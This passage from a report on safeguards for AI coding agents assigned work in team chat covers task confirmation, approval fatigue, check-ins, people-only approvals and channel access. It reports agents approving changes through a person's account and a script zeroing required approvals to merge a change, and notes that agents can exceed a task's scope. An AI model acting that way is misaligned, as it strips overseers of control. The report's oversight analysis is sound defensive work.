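In the incidents, agents got past limits that existed only as instructions or assumptions. A company can have software enforce some of these limits, such as a rule that only approvals from people count. Software can't enforce the second engineer's remark about Thursday until somebody works out what it meant. So a team that assigns work in chat also needs a person to pay attention at the right moment, which is harder to arrange than a software setting.

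The table matches the main safeguards to the failures they address. "Tested" means researchers measured an effect, and "practiced" means a company uses the safeguard but hasn't published a comparison.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Unclear request | The agent restates the task and a named person confirms it | Tested on developers planning alone | Minutes of work, plus waiting |
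| No owner | The team records one owner before work starts | Proposed; a related trial measured review speed | Some requests wait for a volunteer |
| Approvals that software may have given | Agents have separate accounts, and only people's approvals count | Separate accounts practiced; the full arrangement proposed | People must submit every approval themselves |
| Too much access | Each channel gets the least it needs, and agents can't change their own rules | Practiced | Administrators' time, and a less useful agent |
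| Too much to review | Risk tiers, sampling, and trial periods for reviewing agents | Practiced | Nobody reads some changes |
| Growing backlog | A limit on open agent changes | Proposed | New requests wait |
| Mistakes found late | Check-ins at milestones | Tested on general tasks, not coding | Interruptions |

### Confirming the task before work starts

When a request is unclear, the simplest remedy is for the agent to post its understanding of the request before it edits anything. In the payments thread, it might write that it will cut retries from five to two in the checkout service, leave the timeout alone, and merge nothing before Thursday's release. A named person then corrects or confirms that understanding.

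*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a more elaborate version. Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager. They planned one using the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, in which the agent proposes a plan in chat, and the other using Waypoint, which turns the plan into a structured document. The document lists what is out of scope, what the agent is assuming and on what evidence, which sources it couldn't reach, and how to tell when the work is finished. Developers can comment on or reject individual assumptions.

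With Waypoint, developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans unaided and checked whether the code reflected the developers' own requests. Agents followed 31 of 33 such requests from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from plans made in the ordinary mode.

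The benefit was narrower than those figures suggest. Six of the seven requests that agents missed in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the tickets' requirements, as did 16 produced without a plan. The researchers had chosen tickets with clear requirements, so there were few misunderstandings for confirmation to correct. Confirmation might help more with a vague request such as "fix this".

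Reviewing and revising a plan, including the agent's revision time, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Some of their added confidence may therefore have come from the plan's format.

Confirmation saves time on average if it takes less than roughly *q* × *R* minutes, where *q* is the share of requests in which it catches a mistake and *R* is the number of minutes each mistake would otherwise waste. In the earlier example, an agent that made each of five independent choices correctly 90% of the time got about 41% of requests wrong. If confirmation catches half of those, *q* is about 0.2. If each mistake would waste an hour, confirmation prevents about 12 minutes of wasted work per request, so a three-minute check is worthwhile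 but an 18-minute one isn't. For an agent that is right 98% of the time on each choice, that figure falls to about three minutes, so even the three-minute check takes about as much time as it saves.

A mistake in a payments system can be much worse than losing an hour. The result also depends heavily on who confirms the plan. One developer Felder and colleagues interviewed said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The product manager could approve a clear plan without knowing what the second engineer meant by Thursday, so the agent should ask the engineer.

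### Prompts that people approve by reflex

Asking for confirmation more often can weaken oversight. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google Cloud whose developers received a constant stream of small approval requests and began clicking "Approve" reflexively to keep up with the agents. Boonstra calls this approval fatigue. The team introduced quiet hours so that developers wouldn't get requests in the evenings and on weekends.

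The largest experiment on this question comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

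Anthropic was arguing for its own checker. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions is what we would expect if people stop reading repeated prompts.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are probably safe, and rejecting a plan can be a way to ask for a revision. But the gap suggests that people engage more with one question about the whole task than with dozens about individual commands. In a team that works through chat, that one question can come before the work starts.

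Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. The share among the others was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they use agents in riskier ways.

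Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into line-by-line comments. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval rates for pull requests from people in the same repositories fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agent changes they could trust, but the pattern is also consistent with fatigue.

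Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, someone who sees "run setup.py" can't easily tell what the script will delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

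### Fewer check-ins at better moments

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Both conditions apply to the payments request.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to schedule check-ins that minimize the expected total time. Each check takes time, but when a mistake is found late, the user has to find the faulty step, correct it and redo everything after it. In an experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Participants finished 13.54% faster with intermediate check-ins than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate check-ins.

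The tasks weren't coding tasks, and the participants were available to respond. In the payments channel, a check-in could pause a 20-minute job for an hour if the engineer is in a meeting. That delay may be acceptable before a merge but annoying before each edit.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) tried to adapt the timing of check-ins to each developer. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry, mentioned by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

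Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer before acting. Developers can set hard limits, such as a folder the agent must never edit, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output. For other actions, a statistical model scores each proposal using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. The agent proceeds silently if the score is high, proceeds but leaves a note for later inspection if it is in the middle, and stops to ask if it is low.

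Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on only two simple tasks involving 11 edits. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and gave Claude Code written instructions expressing similar preferences. A separate language model classified four of the edits as needing a check-in.

| Developer | System | Check-ins | Needed check-ins caught |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
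| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written instructions | 0 | None needed |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but it interrupted that developer twice unnecessarily and the permissive developer four times for no benefit. The study ran each condition once, with no human participants, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not that it improves oversight.

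Approval fatigue could undermine this approach. Hedwig infers that developers who approve at least 90% of actions want fewer check-ins. If Hedwig users approved actions at the 97% rate seen among Claude Code users, a typical user would pass that threshold, even without reading what they approved. Hedwig also records how carefully people review changes, which could help it distinguish trust from fatigue, but nobody has tested whether it does. In a shared channel, Hedwig would also need a rule for whose approvals to learn from.

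### Recording an owner

The person who confirms the task could also become its owner. The agent would then ask one question, "Who on the payments team will take this?", and put the answer in the pull request. If the owner left the company, their recurring tasks would stop until somebody else took them over.

In Meta's trial, naming a reviewer sped up reviews, which supports the general idea of asking one person for a review instead of a team. Many practitioners in the earlier survey wanted to know who would maintain an AI-written change.

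This rule holds up requesters who can't find anyone to take responsibility for a change. If no payments engineer will do so for a payments change, the agent doesn't start. That would frustrate a product manager with a genuine problem, but the company would discover that the change had no owner before work began, rather than after payments failed.

### Approvals that only people can give

Manji proposes giving each agent its own account and letting only people hold the credentials for approving changes. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The repository therefore also needs a CODEOWNERS file that lists only people, and a rule that one of them must approve each change. Agents can still comment and click "approve", but their approval doesn't satisfy the rule.

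Manji also wants a record of who made the decision, through a channel the agent can't use. A person's own approval would work, as long as no agent has access to their account.

Most of these safeguards are still proposals. Only one of the eight measures in Manji's checklist was in place during the study, a fix that made the merge script read the correct test result. Agents were still using his account three days after the study ended. He plans to adopt the separate accounts and the people-only rule before the company's audit.

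The delay is understandable, because the old arrangement saved work. In under three weeks, his account gave 86 approvals to work by colleagues or their agents, nearly six each working day, and agents submitted all of them. Under the new rule, a person would have to submit each one. The rule wouldn't make that person read the code, but it would establish who made the decision.

Boonstra's team lets reviewers in distant time zones approve a change on the condition that its tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays. This approval is safe if a required check enforces the condition. No such check enforces "Wait until after Thursday," so Manji advises requesting changes instead of approving with a comment.

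### Limiting access by channel

Claude Tag already has many of the access controls a cautious team would want. Administrators can turn Claude on only in chosen channels, limit each channel's spending, and restrict who can give it work. On the Enterprise plan, they can restrict use to certain roles. If the support worker lacked one of those roles, Claude could still read their description of the timeouts but wouldn't treat it as an instruction.

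These restrictions are optional. The role restriction applies everywhere, so a company can't let the product manager assign work in a design channel but not in the payments channel. It also covers only messages that people send themselves, so Claude can still respond when an app or bot mentions it. Anthropic's own incident involved one agent asking another for code in Slack.

Administrators also have to check where access comes from. According to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, a bundle of tools and permissions can apply to one channel, a workspace or every connected workspace. If an administrator deletes a channel's own settings, Claude may still work there with the tools and permissions it inherits from the workspace. A team that wants the payments code to be accessible only from the payments channel should grant access only in that channel.

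No agent should be able to change the rules it works under. At Bashi AI, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Denying agents administrator rights would have prevented this, but a person would then have to handle emergencies.

Access limits can't ensure that an agent does the right task. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can respect every permission and still exceed the scope of its task. An agent with permission to edit the checkout code can shorten the retry limit, lengthen the timeout, and make dozens of changes that nobody requested.

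### Using reviewers' attention well

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. Anthropic handles this problem by sorting code into tiers by risk, according to Clinton. In some codebases a person must approve every change, while in others agents review the changes and people check only a sample of those the agents approved.

New reviewing agents start in "shadow mode", a trial period in which a person must approve their comments. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past the agents. This seems a sensible way to test a reviewer before relying on it. Clinton doesn't report how long the trials last, how many agents fail them, or how large the samples are.

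Sampling is better at revealing a bad reviewer than at catching a particular mistake. If people check a random 5% of automated approvals, the sample has a 5% chance of including any one flawed change, but if an agent wrongly approves 20 changes, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one. The company would probably learn that something was wrong, but a payments bug might already have charged customers twice. Payments code therefore belongs in the tier that people always review, even when a change is only two lines.

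A team could also limit how many agent pull requests can be open at once. If a reviewer handles ten a day and the limit is five, nothing should wait much longer than half a day. New requests would wait in the channel before the agent started on them, and people could withdraw any that no longer mattered. This estimate follows from the queue model described earlier, and no published trial appears to have tested such a limit on coding agents. The limit would need an exception for urgent repairs.

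### When to write a ticket instead

The developers Felder and colleagues interviewed often sent small changes straight to an agent, but planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components, and work that depended on other teams. One who skipped planning early on received "a huge changeset that I cannot review". After the experiment, another developer said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but the faster ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

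The size of a code change is a reasonable first guide to whether the request belongs in chat, but it fails for the payments request. That change is tiny, yet two engineers disagree about it, the timing matters, and a mistake could charge customers twice. A ticket or written specification is better when people still have to make a decision, when more than one team must agree to it, or when somebody will need to know the reasons months later. Chat works well for a wrong label or a failing test, where everyone can recognize the right result and undo a bad one.

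Writing more doesn't guarantee a better result. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. A good compromise between chat and a ticket would be for the agent to draft the ticket from the thread and the owner to correct it. This would keep the engineers' comments, which a product manager writing from memory might leave out.

### The payments request with safeguards

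Suppose the company adopts a minimal set of safeguards. The agent must restate the task and get a named owner's confirmation before it edits anything. A payments engineer must approve the pull request from an account that no agent can use. The agent can't approve changes or alter branch protection.

On Tuesday, the product manager writes "@agent can you fix this?" as before. The agent asks who on the payments team will own the change, and the second engineer volunteers. When the agent restates the request, it applies the Thursday limit only to retries. The engineer corrects it, saying that the limit covers the whole checkout, and chooses fewer retries.

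The agent opens a draft pull request on Wednesday. The second engineer blocks the merge by requesting changes, with a note to wait for Thursday's release, and lifts the block after the release. The first engineer, who had preferred a longer timeout, then reviews the change, tests it against a slow payment provider and approves it, so everyone knows whom to ask if payments fail on Friday.

This costs the engineers perhaps 20 minutes between them, and the product manager waits two days for a two-line change. Some failures also remain.

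| What can still go wrong | Why the safeguards don't prevent it |
| :-- | :-- |
| The second engineer confirms without reading | Software can require an answer but not attention |
| Another team has a deadline that nobody in the thread knows about | The agent can't restate it, and the owner can't correct it |
| Fewer retries turn out to be the wrong fix | Both engineers may have missed the same problem |
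| The first engineer lets a personal agent approve the change | A company can forbid sharing an account, but may not be able to detect it |
| The release slips to Friday | The second engineer may lift the block on Thursday anyway |

People may also avoid the safeguards. Teams use chat because a request takes only a few words, so a product manager who has to find an owner every time may instead ask an engineer to run an agent privately. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue had been pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, toward bypassing checks entirely.

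When a problem is urgent, such as failing checkouts that are losing the shop sales, few teams will wait two days for a release to pass. They need an emergency route in which one person can authorize the repair at once and a second person reviews it afterwards. That later review doesn't always happen. Four of the changes that Bashi AI merged while its approval rule was suspended never got an approval.
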